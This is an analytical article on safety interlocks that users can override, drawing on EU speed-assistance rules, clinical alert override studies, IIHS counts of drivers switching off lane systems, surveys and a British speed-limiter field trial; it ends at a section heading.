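# Design lessons from overrideable safety interlocks in consumer automation

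## What is a safety interlock that users can override?

A safety interlock is a built-in safeguard that blocks, limits or interrupts an action judged unsafe. In the narrow engineering sense, it is a device that physically prevents the action, such as the switch that stops a microwave oven when its door opens. More broadly, the term includes warnings that require a response. Many consumer products now have interlocks that users can bypass or switch off, such as speed assistance in cars, alarms on medical devices, parental controls and browser warnings. AI agents (systems that take actions, such as running commands or sending messages) have a similar safeguard when they ask users to approve a step.

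Intelligent speed assistance, compulsory in new cars in the European Union, is one example. The car determines the speed limit from road signs, digital maps or both. In one permitted design, it then cuts engine power at the limit, and a driver who wants to go faster presses the accelerator further. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires that the driver can do this by a "positive action" such as pressing the pedal "harder or deeper". The limiter turns back on automatically, for instance once the car has slowed to the limit.

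That press of the pedal is an override, which gets the driver past the safeguard once and leaves it on for the next occasion. Switching the system off is a deactivation, which lasts for a period, here until the car is next started. A standing exception exempts one class of cases indefinitely while the rest of the safeguard keeps working. European cars allow only a small one, letting the driver permanently silence the chime that marks a change of speed limit. An AI agent's allow rule is a much larger exception, because it lets the agent take a whole class of actions without asking again. A workaround defeats the safeguard in a way its designers did not provide, such as putting tape over the camera. The Commission's rules require a failure warning when a sensor is blocked. They also require manufacturers either to explain to the testers how they guard against simple tampering or to provide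 a second way to check that the system works.

The distinction between overriding and deactivating a safeguard matters because a driver who overrides it is responding to a particular stretch of road, while deactivating it also removes it on roads the driver hasn't reached yet. The European Transport Safety Council wanted carmakers to require a sequence of actions for deactivation, partly so that drivers could tell it more clearly from a temporary override.

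An interlock that the user can pass is a soft stop. A hard stop is one that the user cannot pass.

### Why designers allow an override at all

The sensor can be wrong. The European Commission said that speed assistance can be misled by problems such as missing, vandalised or misplaced signs, bad weather and complicated local restrictions, and described the system as "best-effort". To be approved, a car must determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test. A car that only just passes may be wrong for one kilometre in ten, and without an override its driver could be stuck at 50 km/h on a road where everyone else is doing 90.

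Enforcing a correct speed limit can also be wrong for a few seconds. A driver halfway through overtaking who sees a lorry coming may need to go faster, and road signs and maps can't show that.

Another reason to allow overrides is that the user may have the authority to decide. European law leaves the driver responsible for obeying the speed limit, and the European Commission's memorandum on the rules described the driver as "always in full control" of the car's speed. It would be odd to hold people responsible for a speed they could not choose. Doctors have an even stronger claim to override prescribing software, because they know the patient and have the legal power to prescribe, while the software applies a general rule about a drug.

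The last reason is commercial. ETSC cited a survey by ACEA, the carmakers' association, that found drivers would be 90% likely to switch off a system with sound warnings. That figure is a prediction rather than a measurement of behaviour, and it comes from an industry with a stake in the rules. Still, the Commission took annoyance seriously enough to cap each sound warning at five seconds.

Better cameras and maps weaken the argument for overrides based on sensor error, but not the one based on the user's right to decide. A designer who allows overrides only because the sensor is poor should therefore expect to revisit the decision as sensing improves.

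### The choices that shape an override

Designers first choose whether a safeguard is on or off by default, and then what resets it to that state. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the law behind the Commission's detailed rules, requires speed assistance to be on at the start of every journey, even if the driver turned it off on the last one. Without such a reset, a safeguard that has been turned off stays off until someone remembers to turn it back on.

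The next feature is the number of steps, which adds to the friction of an override along with time, effort and explanation. Pushing a pedal involves almost no friction, but under the same law, switching off automatic emergency braking must take a sequence of actions. Turning a system back on can involve friction too, and the Commission ruled that switching speed assistance back on may take no more actions than switching it off.

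Designers separately choose who may override an interlock. In a car, the driver can override it. With parental controls, the person who can lift the safeguard is usually not the person it restrains.

Some designs require users to give a reason for an override. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which doctors could dismiss only by picking a reason from a list. They overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (about 60%). The most common reason, given 283 times, was that the doctor would repeat the blood pressure measurement. In another 182 cases, the doctor deferred the decision by choosing "remind me next visit". Without the list, an analyst would have known that doctors overrode most of the alerts, but not that they often meant to check the reading first.

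Finally, products differ in whether they record overrides. Speed assistance is not allowed to keep data on particular speeding incidents beyond what the system itself or other vehicle rules require. The crash recorder in the same car must store the state of the safety systems around a collision, and the driver cannot turn it off. Limiting what is recorded protects privacy but leaves researchers with less data on overrides.

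### What an override rate is a rate of

Headline override rates often omit the denominator. Studies commonly report the share of alerts overridden, of distance travelled with the system overridden, of users who ever overrode it, or of devices found switched off. These measures can differ widely. Suppose 100 drivers each cover 1,000 km in a month and get 20 alerts. Ten override every alert, forty override once, and fifty never do. Each override lasts one kilometre, and on the last day an inspector finds the system switched off in three of the cars. The override rate is then 12% of alerts, 0.24% of distance, 50% of users, or 3% of devices.

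| Denominator | Override rate in the example | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 240 of 2,000, or 12% | A system that is switched off gives no alerts, so deactivation drops out of the count |
| Distance | 240 of 100,000 km, or 0.24% | Long stretches with no occasion to override dilute it |
| Users who ever did it | 50 of 100, or 50% | It can only rise as the study goes on |
| Devices found off | 3 of 100, or 3% | It misses momentary overrides and depends on when the inspector looks |

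All four figures describe the same drivers in the same month. Converting one into another requires knowing how often alerts occur, how long an override lasts and how unevenly overrides are spread across drivers, and published studies seldom give all of that. The inspector's figure can be especially misleading for default-on systems, because an inspection just after the engine starts will find nearly every system on, even if many drivers switch it off a minute later.

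Good study designs collect several measures. Under the European rules, carmakers report the share of time or distance with speed assistance switched off and, separately, the share with the limit overridden. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* describes a planned test of an alert that prompts doctors to order naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The trial will measure acceptance both per alert and by whether each patient had at least one accepted order. Different kinds of signal also need separate counts. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, separate software alerts from bedside monitor alarms because the two come from different sources and need different responses.

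Computer logs can also undercount overrides, the numerator of the override rate. An emergency department in Seoul first reported an override rate of 61.9% for its drug alerts, based on its computer log. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, then read the patients' records for a sample of 382 alerts and found a rate of 92.9%. Many doctors had dropped the order when the alert appeared, which the log counted as compliance, and then prescribed the same thing again. The new study counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override. Of the 182 sampled cases that the log had listed as not overridden, at least 155 were overrides. Two other things explain part of the gap: the sample came from 20 drug orders whose alerts doctors often overrode, and the hospital had changed its alert database in the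 meantime.

### Why most alerts can be false

Whether a high override rate is bad news depends on how many of the alerts were true. Three quantities settle that: the base rate *p*, which is the share of situations that are really dangerous; the detection rate *d*, the share of dangerous situations that set off an alert; and the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of harmless situations that set one off as well. Then

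share of alerts that are true = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose a danger arises once in 1,000 situations, and a detector catches 99% of dangerous cases but also raises an alert in 5% of harmless ones. In 100,000 situations, 100 are dangerous, and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless and produce 4,995 false alerts. The user therefore sees 5,094 alerts, of which only 1.9%, or about one in 51, are true.

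The detector in this example is a good one, but harmless situations are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that because collisions are rare, only a small proportion of collision alarms will be true, even when the system is sensitive and its false-alarm rate is low.

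The formula also shows that reducing false alarms helps more than improving detection. Raising detection from 99% to 100% leaves the share of true alerts at about 2%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises it to 9%. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1%. Designers can also limit alerts to situations where danger is more common. If one situation in 100 is dangerous, one in six of the original detector's alerts is true.

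In practice, designers often accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real hazards. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*, a review of hospital ordering software, notes this preference and adds that doctors may disagree about which alerts are safe to remove. Nuisance alerts include both false alerts and true ones that call for no action, for example because the doctor already knows of the risk and is monitoring the patient.

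### Counting the overrides that were wrong

With 1.9% of alerts true, a user with perfect judgement would override 98.1% of them and avoid all 99 of the dangers that the detector caught, while a user who dismissed every alert unread would override 100% and avoid none. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a high override rate alone whether users are judging alerts well or ignoring them.

The Seoul study shows the same thing with real cases. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged that only 28 of the 382 alerts suited the patient's condition. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, and the reviewers found 340 of those overrides justified. The other 15 were about 4% of all overrides, but more than half of the 28 alerts that deserved attention. Only the second figure measures how often appropriate alerts failed to protect patients. It is rough because the reviewers' agreement on the doctors' responses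 was only fair, and because the alerts appeared as text beside the order and needed no click, so doctors could easily miss them.

Researchers often report the share of overrides that were appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, used the share that reviewers judged appropriate as its main outcome. This is a fair test of the doctors' reasoning, but when most alerts are false, the result will look reassuring no matter how many true alerts doctors ignore.

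A lower override rate need not mean better overrides, either. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in American primary care, from a system whose operators had already screened out unimportant warnings. Doctors accepted 40% of them. Reviewers judged 158 (32%) of 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often to be inappropriate. Some put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. Sampling heavy overriders probably inflated that share, so comparing it with Seoul's 4% doesn't show which group of doctors made better decisions. But the gap is consistent with the arithmetic, since a careless override is more likely to be a mistake when more of the alerts are true.

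### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley gave this field its standard vocabulary in a 1997 paper on how people work with automation. Use is an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers had ignored the base rate of the danger when they traded false alarms against missed dangers. Abuse is designers and managers automating a function without due regard for its effects on the people who have to live with it.

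*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each of the two user errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

Overriding a false alert is ordinary, competent use, not misuse or disuse. Disuse begins when the user stops looking at alerts, and false alerts encourage this through habituation, the weakening response to a signal that repeats without consequence. The Seoul records also include eight cases of misuse, in which doctors changed an order because of an alert that did not fit the patient, and the reviewers judged the change wrong. Those eight cases count as successes in an override rate. Users are not solely to blame for either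 error, because abuse by designers, Parasuraman and Riley's fourth term, can promote both. A manufacturer that ships an alert with one true warning in 51 has largely determined how its customers will treat it.

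## How many drivers switch off safety systems, and which designs do they keep on?

The most direct evidence on how drivers treat car warnings comes from three studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In each, observers visited dealerships and checked the settings of vehicles brought in for service. They looked mainly at lane systems, which respond when a car drifts over a lane marking and the driver has not signalled. All the lane systems kept their last setting from one trip to the next, so if one was off, either someone had switched it off or it had come that way from the factory. Such inspections would reveal little about how drivers treat systems that turn back on by default each time the car starts.

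### From a third of cars to 87%

In the first count, in 2015, observers checked Hondas at two dealerships near Washington, DC. Lane departure warning was on in about a third of 184 cars, according to IIHS's *Crashes avoided* (2016). Forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to an imminent crash with the vehicle ahead, was on in all but one. Both figures come from the same cars, so a general dislike of driver aids can't explain the difference.

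Lane warnings are more often a nuisance than collision warnings. The system treats a missing turn signal as a sign that the car is drifting, so drivers who change lanes without signalling get alerts that feel false. The lane warning was also easier to switch off, with a single button, whereas the collision warning in two of the three Honda models took several steps through a settings menu. The third model, the CR-V, had a button for its collision system too, and none of the six CR-Vs had it off. Six cars prove little, but they fit the idea that drivers need both a reason to switch a system off and an easy way to do it.

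A year later, IIHS expanded the count to nine makes. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) found lane systems on in 51% of 983 vehicles, compared with 93% for front crash prevention (collision warning, automatic braking or both) and 99% for blind-spot monitoring. Owners whose lane system was off were more likely to find its warnings distracting and unnecessary. Most optional settings were still at their factory defaults, so drivers hadn't always chosen to keep the systems that were on.

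In the latest count, from August to October 2023, lane systems were on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles from six makes (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024, *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*).

The jump from 51% to 87% overstates the change in drivers' behaviour, because the mix of makes also changed. The observers spent extra weeks at Mazda and Volvo dealerships, and those two makes supplied 60% of the 2023 sample. Lane systems were on in 96% of the Mazdas and Volvos but in only 73% of the Fords, Hondas, Hyundais and Kias combined. Still, Fords, Hondas and Volvos were each more likely to have lane departure prevention switched on in the 2023 sample than in the 2016 one.

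Crash recorders provide a check that doesn't depend on who visits a dealership. *EDR Reported Driver Usage of Crash Avoidance Systems for Honda Vehicles*, by Wiacek, Firey and Mynatt, uses data the US road safety regulator collected from 150 Hondas after crashes between 2017 and 2021. Lane systems had been on in 73 of them (49%), and collision warning with automatic braking in 149. The share of Hondas with lane systems on was about a third in 2015, half in the crash records and 75% in 2023. Cars with a useful system switched off should crash more often, so crash records would understate how many drivers keep the collision system on. Even so, only one of the 150 cars had it off.

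The IIHS samples are limited to one metropolitan area, where people are richer and better educated than the American average, and in 2023 to makes that agreed to take part. Lane systems were 2% less likely to be on for every additional 10,000 miles a car had been driven, but because each car was observed only once, the data can't show when or why a driver stopped using the system.

### What changed in the cars

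In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Aimee Cox, the 2023 study's lead author, attributed the decline in opting out to both better designs and growing acceptance of such systems. The designs had changed in three ways since 2016.

Lane departure prevention warns the driver and also nudges a drifting car back with a small steering correction or light braking on one side. In 2016, 44% of the cars had it, and those cars were 35% more likely to have their lane system on than cars with a warning alone. By 2023, 99% had it. Cox and colleagues calculate an advantage of 54% for that year, but the comparison rests on 22 warning-only cars, made up of 12 Mazdas that all had the warning on and 10 Hyundais of which only one did. Some drivers don't want the steering correction. Among the Fords, 42% had the warning on with the correction off, more than the 35% that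 had the correction on.

Many makes also replaced sounds with vibration in the steering wheel or seat. In 2016, vibrating warnings were on in 54% of the cars that had them and beeping warnings in 46%, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017). In 2023, the two makes that still relied mainly on sound, Hyundai and Kia, had the lowest use, at 63% and 56%. Both also used a one-press button, which could have been the cause, but Ford combined such a button with vibration and reached 78%. Cox and colleagues also cite a large American field test in which drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one.

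The last change moved the off switch from a button to a settings menu. In 2016, the Volvo XC90 was the only model IIHS observed whose lane system had to be switched off through a menu, and 86% of those cars had it on. By 2023, about half the cars used a menu. Lane systems were on in 93% of the cars with a menu and 81% of those with a button. After adjusting for make, age, mileage, type of system and the insured driver's age and sex, Cox and colleagues estimated the menu's advantage at 15%.

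The Mazdas complicate this result. In 452 of them, one press of a button switched the lane system off until someone switched it back on, yet only 1% were off. In another 254, switching it off for more than one trip required the menu, and practically none were off. The extra steps made almost no difference because hardly any Mazda owner seems to have wanted the system off. Those 254 cars also had a button that suspended several driver aids for a single trip. The observers recorded the menu setting, so they could not detect use of this button, and some owners counted as users may have regularly driven without lane assistance.

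All three findings are associations, because IIHS did not randomly assign cars to have a button or a menu, or a beep or a vibration. People choose their cars, and each make sells its own combination of alert, steering behaviour and controls, so statistical adjustment can do little to separate the effects of features that nearly always come together. By 2023, drivers had also had seven more years to get used to lane systems, which could have raised use under any design. The evidence for vibration is somewhat better than the rest because it includes drivers choosing between two alerts in the same vehicle.

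### Speed warnings that flash and speed warnings that sound

The 2023 observers also checked speed warnings. The visual warning flashes the speed-limit sign on the instrument panel, or turns it red, when the driver goes too fast. IIHS found the visual warning on in 71% of the cars that had one. An added warning sound was on in only 14% of the cars that offered it.

The 71% figure is high largely because of Volvo. Volvos made up 724 of the 1,214 cars with speed warnings, and 90% of them had the warnings on, compared with about 42% of the other five makes combined. But the difference between visual and audible warnings also appears among Volvos alone, where only 15% of the 580 cars that offered the audible warning had it on. Differences between the buyers of different makes cannot explain that gap.

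Factory settings might explain how many of the speed warnings were set. According to the manual for one 2017 Mazda, the car leaves the factory with the speed limit displayed and the warning off. Of the Mazdas, 77% had exactly that setting and 2% had the sound on, so if the other Mazdas had the same default, most owners left it unchanged. Honda's manuals list the visual warning as on by default in three of the five models with the feature, and it was on in 78% of the Hondas. Cox and colleagues did not know every make's factory settings, so some of the 86% of cars with the sound off may belong to people who rejected it, and others to people who never found the menu.

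In an earlier IIHS survey, over 60% of drivers said they would keep an audible speed warning on if their car had one. About 80% would accept a warning that sounded at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 or 2 mph over. Drivers' actual settings show a similar pattern. Among those who used only the visual warning, about 70% had it set to trigger at the limit itself, compared with 53% of those who also had the sound on. More people may tolerate a sound that starts slightly later, although nobody has yet tested this by changing the default in one group of cars and not in another.

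### What drivers say they do

Surveys report much higher rates of switching off. Which?, the British consumer organisation, polled 1,561 UK car owners in January 2025, and 54% said they turned off one or more of five driver aids at least some of the time. The share was 46% for speed assistance, 42% for lane keeping and 34% for emergency braking. Most of those who switched off speed assistance felt they didn't need it, while half of those who switched off lane keeping called it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

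A later British survey had lower figures. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech Meant To Save* describes a summer 2026 poll of 1,350 motorists, funded by a chain of car dealers. In it, 21.3% disabled emergency braking and nearly 18% avoided lane keeping.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, commissioned the largest European survey. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) reports answers from 13,374 drivers, mostly German or Austrian, whom the clubs recruited online. It found that 30.7% actively switched lane keeping off. Drivers choose to turn on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and only 12.8% actively switched it off. The respondents mostly drove often and were interested in technology, so the wider public may be less patient with these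 systems.

Professional drivers' switch-off rates vary the most from system to system. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 truck drivers, in which 56% switched off lane keeping, 16% speed assistance and 5% emergency braking. About a third had received no briefing on how the systems worked, and 45% had relied on informal instructions from colleagues.

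In *Australian drivers are turning off “annoying” safety systems, study shows*, Smy reports a survey of people who had made claims with the insurer AAMI. Almost one in five switched off some driver aid, and 45% of that group named lane systems as the first they switched off. Smy also says that 16% of Australian drivers turn off emergency braking, but this is probably 16% of the people who switch something off, because it is just below the 17% for adaptive cruise control, which is a share of that group. If so, only about 3% of all the drivers surveyed switch off emergency braking.

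| Source | Whom or what it covers | What the percentages count | Lane system | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which? | 1,561 UK car owners | Switch it off at least some of the time | 42% | 34% |
| Carscoops | 1,350 UK motorists | Avoid lane keeping; disable braking | Nearly 18% | 21.3% |
| MdynamiX | 13,374 drivers, mostly German or Austrian | Actively switch it off | 30.7% | Not covered |
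| ETSC | More than 500 German truck drivers | Switch it off | 56% | 5% |
| Smy | Australian insurance claimants | Share of those who switch something off | 45% | 16% (probably the same base) |
| Cox and colleagues | Cars at US dealerships, 2023 | Found off | 13% | 7% |
| Wiacek and colleagues | 150 crashed Hondas, US | Off at the time of the crash | 51% | 1% |

The percentages count different things, so figures from different rows can't be ranked against each other. The levels vary, but drivers switch off lane systems more than emergency braking in every row that covers both, except the 2026 British poll. This is consistent with false alarms leading drivers to switch systems off, since lane systems react many times in ordinary driving and emergency braking very rarely.

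The European answers also cast some doubt on the American finding about steering. Of the FIA respondents, 54.4% named unpleasant interventions as a reason for switching lane keeping off, and only 27.9% named unpleasant warnings. American drivers seem to prefer a car that steers to one that beeps, but European drivers who switch the system off may be comparing steering interventions with no intervention at all. Satisfaction also varied by road type. The share of completely satisfied users minus the share of dissatisfied ones was −24 percentage points on country roads and −7.5 on motorways. One Hyundai owner told Which? that her car corrected her steering when she crossed the centre line to get round parked cars.

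Experts disagree about how early a system should act. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier IIHS study in which drivers more often left on the lane systems that steered sooner and prevented more drifts. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses vehicle risk for insurers, told Which? that a car set to intervene sooner is more insurable "but also more annoying to drive". Both can be true if drivers welcome an early correction when the car is drifting but find it irritating when they mean to cross the line.

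### A third of drivers, or one car in fourteen?

The two kinds of evidence can differ widely, as they do for emergency braking. In the Which? survey, 34% of owners said they switched it off at least some of the time, while IIHS found front crash prevention switched on in 96% of cars.

The 96% figure slightly overstates how many drivers kept automatic braking on, because it counts cars with either the collision warning or the braking on. Braking itself was on in 93%. The 96% covers only the 293 vehicles in the sample whose drivers could make a lasting change to the setting. The system was completely off in 14% of the Ford F-150 pickups, whose owners can disable it in case they fit something like a snowplough to the front bumper. No other vehicle in the count had it completely off, although some Hyundai and Kia drivers had reduced it to a warning.

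The survey question alone could explain the remaining gap. Suppose that 34% of drivers switch emergency braking off on one journey in five. It would then be off in 6.8% of cars on any given journey, and an observer would find it on in about 93%. Nobody has measured how often the drivers in the Which? survey switch it off, so this shows only that the two results are compatible.

The reset rule probably matters less, and part of its effect should run in the opposite direction. Hyundai told Which? that British drivers can deactivate its driver aids each time they start the car, which implies that the aids come back on at the next start. Drivers who dislike a system can switch it off again on every trip, which could raise the number who say they sometimes do. But this can't explain why so few American cars had the braking off. In those cars, the braking stayed off until someone turned it back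 on, so even occasional annoyance should have left it off in more of them.

The effects of country and car are harder to separate. A Which? journalist who had driven 11 recent cars in Britain said some of them braked for crossroads that did not exist, and drivers who often experience this have a better reason to switch the system off. The American cars were a mix of older models, pickups and some newer Hyundais and Kias. Most other recent models were not counted because their makers no longer let drivers turn the system off permanently. But surveys also disagree, from roughly 3% in Australia to 34% in Britain. To find out how much the country matters, researchers would have to ask owners of the same models in each country the same question, and preferably check the answers against the cars' logs.

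### Euro NCAP's definition of default-on

Euro NCAP, the voluntary programme that gives new European cars their star ratings, now rewards default-on safety functions. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) defines these as functions that are on at the start of every journey and that the driver cannot switch off "with a single momentary push of a button". Requiring a long press, a second confirmation or the use of a menu would all seem to satisfy the wording. A journey ends only when the driver has switched the car off and opened the door, so stopping the engine at a level crossing does not turn a function back on.

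None of the lane systems in the IIHS counts would have met this definition, because all of them kept their last setting. The counts give some support for making systems harder to switch off, as the rule does, because they compare menus with buttons. They give no support for making systems turn back on at every start. Cox and colleagues recommend that American carmakers adopt this reset as well, but their method could not show whether drivers would accept it or switch the system off again each time.

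Euro NCAP applies the default-on definition to only some functions. The speed limit display and the visual warning for exceeding the limit must be default-on. Functions that actively hold the car to the limit must instead be simple to switch on or off at any time, and anything beyond the legal minimum need not be default-on. Emergency lane keeping, which steers when the car is about to leave the road or enter the path of other traffic, is default-on by definition, but the definitions of ordinary lane keeping and lane departure warning include no such condition. Among lane systems, the default-on condition therefore applies to the function that should intervene least often, and so annoy drivers least.

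Under the 2026 protocol, a test laboratory also drives each car at least 2,000 km on public roads in three to five countries, with at least a tenth of the distance after dark, and scores how accurately the car reads speed limits. According to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), such independent checks had previously been limited to the test track. Which? expects the new tests to consider driver-friendliness too, and to make it harder for manufacturers to design a system simply to pass. The route may be easier for the systems than ordinary driving, though. At least 60% of it must be on motorways and no more than 30% on roads between towns, and drivers in the FIA survey were least satisfied with lane keeping on country roads.

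## How do drivers use the override in speed assistance?

Speed assistance in European cars comes back on at every start, unlike the lane systems in the American counts, which stayed off once a driver had switched them off. Drivers who dislike it therefore have to switch it off again on each journey. The EU has required it in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. British law doesn't require it, according to Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently*, but carmakers include it in British cars because they sell so many vehicles in the EU.

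Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council regulation lets drivers either switch speed assistance off or override it. It requires that "it shall be possible to switch off the system" and that speed assistance "shall not affect the possibility, for the drivers, of exceeding" the speed it prompts. A limiter that drivers could not override would therefore be illegal, even if they could switch it off before setting out.

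### How the car responds to speeding

Under the European Commission's detailed rules, the car must identify the new limit within two seconds of passing a numerical sign, whether it relies on signs, maps or both. This applies to signs that are undamaged, uncovered and in clear view for at least a second, in weather that doesn't hide them. The car need not account for limits that depend on rain, the time of day or whether it is towing a trailer. Manufacturers must keep the system accurate for 14 years and, if it uses maps, supply free updates at least once a year for the first seven.

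Once the car exceeds the limit, the system responds in one of four ways, which the manufacturer chooses.

| Feedback | When it starts | Longest it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing symbol, then a sound | Symbol within 1.5 seconds; sound after 3 to 6 seconds | 5 seconds of sound |
| Flashing symbol, then a vibrating or stiffer accelerator | Symbol within 1.5 seconds; pedal after 3 to 6 seconds | 12 seconds of pedal feedback |
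| Stiffer accelerator alone | Within 1.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Speed control | Within 1.5 seconds | No time limit |

The delay before the sound depends on how fast the car is going. A driver holding 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone sees the symbol flash and, after five seconds, hears a sound for up to five more seconds. The car then gives no new warning while the driver holds that speed, unless the limit drops.

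Speed control cuts engine power and, in cars and vans, may also brake gently. The Commission does not allow a design that drivers can override only by flooring the accelerator, unless they choose that stricter setting themselves. An override ends when the car slows to the limit, when the driver has kept their foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds, or when the limit drops.

If the driver does nothing, a car with a warning sound keeps speeding and the warning ends by itself, while a car with speed control slows to the limit. The override rate for speed control therefore counts deliberate acts, while the nearest equivalent for a warning sound also includes cases where the driver never noticed the warning.

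### How drivers switch it off

A driver may switch off the whole system, or only the warning or the speed control. Manufacturers may also let drivers turn off the sound or pedal feedback while keeping the flashing symbol, or add a button that mutes a single warning. An indicator light must stay on while the whole system is off, but has to stay on for only ten seconds if just part of it is off.

Neither Article 6 nor the Commission's rules on deactivation set a minimum number of steps, so a single press can be enough to switch speed assistance off, unlike with emergency braking. The inconvenience comes mainly from repetition. Someone who makes four trips a day and never wants speed assistance has to switch it off nearly 1,500 times a year. The system may wait until the driver's door has opened before coming back on.

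### The dispute over the sound

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, asked the Commission to remove the sound from the rules in its *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* (2020). In its *Justification of the Changes to the draft Commission Delegated Act*, it proposed allowing only the stiffer pedal and speed control. ETSC argued that a delayed warning would do less to make drivers keep to the limit, and it wanted the Commission to consider other types of feedback only once there was evidence for them.

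ETSC's *Risk weakening Intelligent Speed Assistance*, a coalition letter to EU ministers, added that no research supported the delayed sound, which had played no part in the preparatory work for the law. According to the letter, audible speeding alerts annoy drivers, who are then likely to switch them off.

The European Commission acknowledged that the consultation had raised doubts about whether the sound was effective and concerns that it could be annoying, but it kept both the sound and the delay. In October 2022, three months after the rules took effect, Jost (2022) wrote in an account of the lobbying that speed assistance "could fail to bring the hoped-for benefits".

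The American counts give some support to ETSC's general point, since few drivers had an audible speed warning on, although factory settings may explain part of that. But if nobody had tested a short, delayed sound, ETSC couldn't know that it would annoy drivers as much as older alerts did. The delay spares drivers who briefly drift over the limit, and the five-second cap limits the irritation. Both also make the warning easier to ignore, and the compromise may have produced a sound that drivers leave on for that reason.

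The Leader's *EU to take control of your speed by 2030* (2026) reported in July that the Commission was examining technology to slow speeding cars automatically. Petrík's Slovak news article, *Pípanie bola len predohra* (2026), more cautiously said the Commission was "allegedly" considering the same plan. Cutting engine power is already one of the four permitted designs, so the plan would make an existing option compulsory. Cars would still have to let drivers override it unless the Parliament and Council also amended Article 6.

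### What 79 British drivers did

The best evidence on overriding predates the law. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) reports a trial in which drivers in Leeds and Leicestershire each used a modified Skoda Fabia for six months. The speed control was off for the first month, when the car only recorded how they drove, then on for four months and off again for the last. The analysis covers 79 drivers and about 570,000 km, including 352,000 km with the system on.

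The car compared its position with a map of speed limits and held back the throttle at the limit, braking if it went more than 2% over. Drivers could override the speed control by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or by flooring the accelerator. The speed control resumed when the car fell below the limit or the driver pressed a green button.

| Speed limit | Distance overridden | Distance over the limit: before | With the system | After |
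|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 13.3% | 43.2% | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| 30 mph | 8.1% | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| 40 mph | 7.7% | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% |
| 50 mph | 7.0% | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| 60 mph | 1.3% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 70 mph | 16.3% | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% |

Weighted by distance driven on each type of road, the override rate is about 9% of distance. The 20 mph figure is weak because it comes from only about 1,000 km of driving with the system on, and half the participants never drove in a 20 mph zone. The 60 mph roads were mostly rural single carriageways, where bends and traffic kept speeds down anyway.

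On 30 mph roads, drivers overrode the system for 8% of the distance but exceeded the limit for 35%. Most of the gap arose because the engineers had left some slack in the throttle so that the car could reach the limit uphill, which let it go slightly over on flat or downhill roads. Drivers also began to rely on the pedal instead of the speedometer.

The share of distance driven above the limit understates the system's effect because it counts 31 mph and 45 mph alike. Higher speeds fell more clearly. On 30 mph roads, the speed that drivers stayed below for 85% of the distance fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph, and on 70 mph roads it fell from 78.0 to 73.7 mph. These figures include stretches where drivers overrode the system.

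Comparing overrides with earlier speeding shows roughly how often drivers insisted on going faster. The distance they drove with the system overridden was about a fifth of the distance they had previously driven above the limit on 30 mph roads, and about half on 70 mph roads. Drivers seem to have accepted the system much more readily in town than on the motorway. Some said they felt at greater risk with it when overtaking or in fast-moving traffic, so keeping up with other cars may explain part of the difference.

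The trial can't show how many drivers would have switched the system off altogether. The car had a button that disabled the system until the engine was next turned off, but participants were supposed to press it only if the equipment failed. European owners are allowed to deactivate speed assistance for any reason, so they might drive without it for more of the distance than these drivers did.

The participants were also probably more cooperative than ordinary owners. They had volunteered, and the researchers excluded people with drink-driving convictions or more than two accidents in the past three years.

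### Who overrode most, and whether it grew

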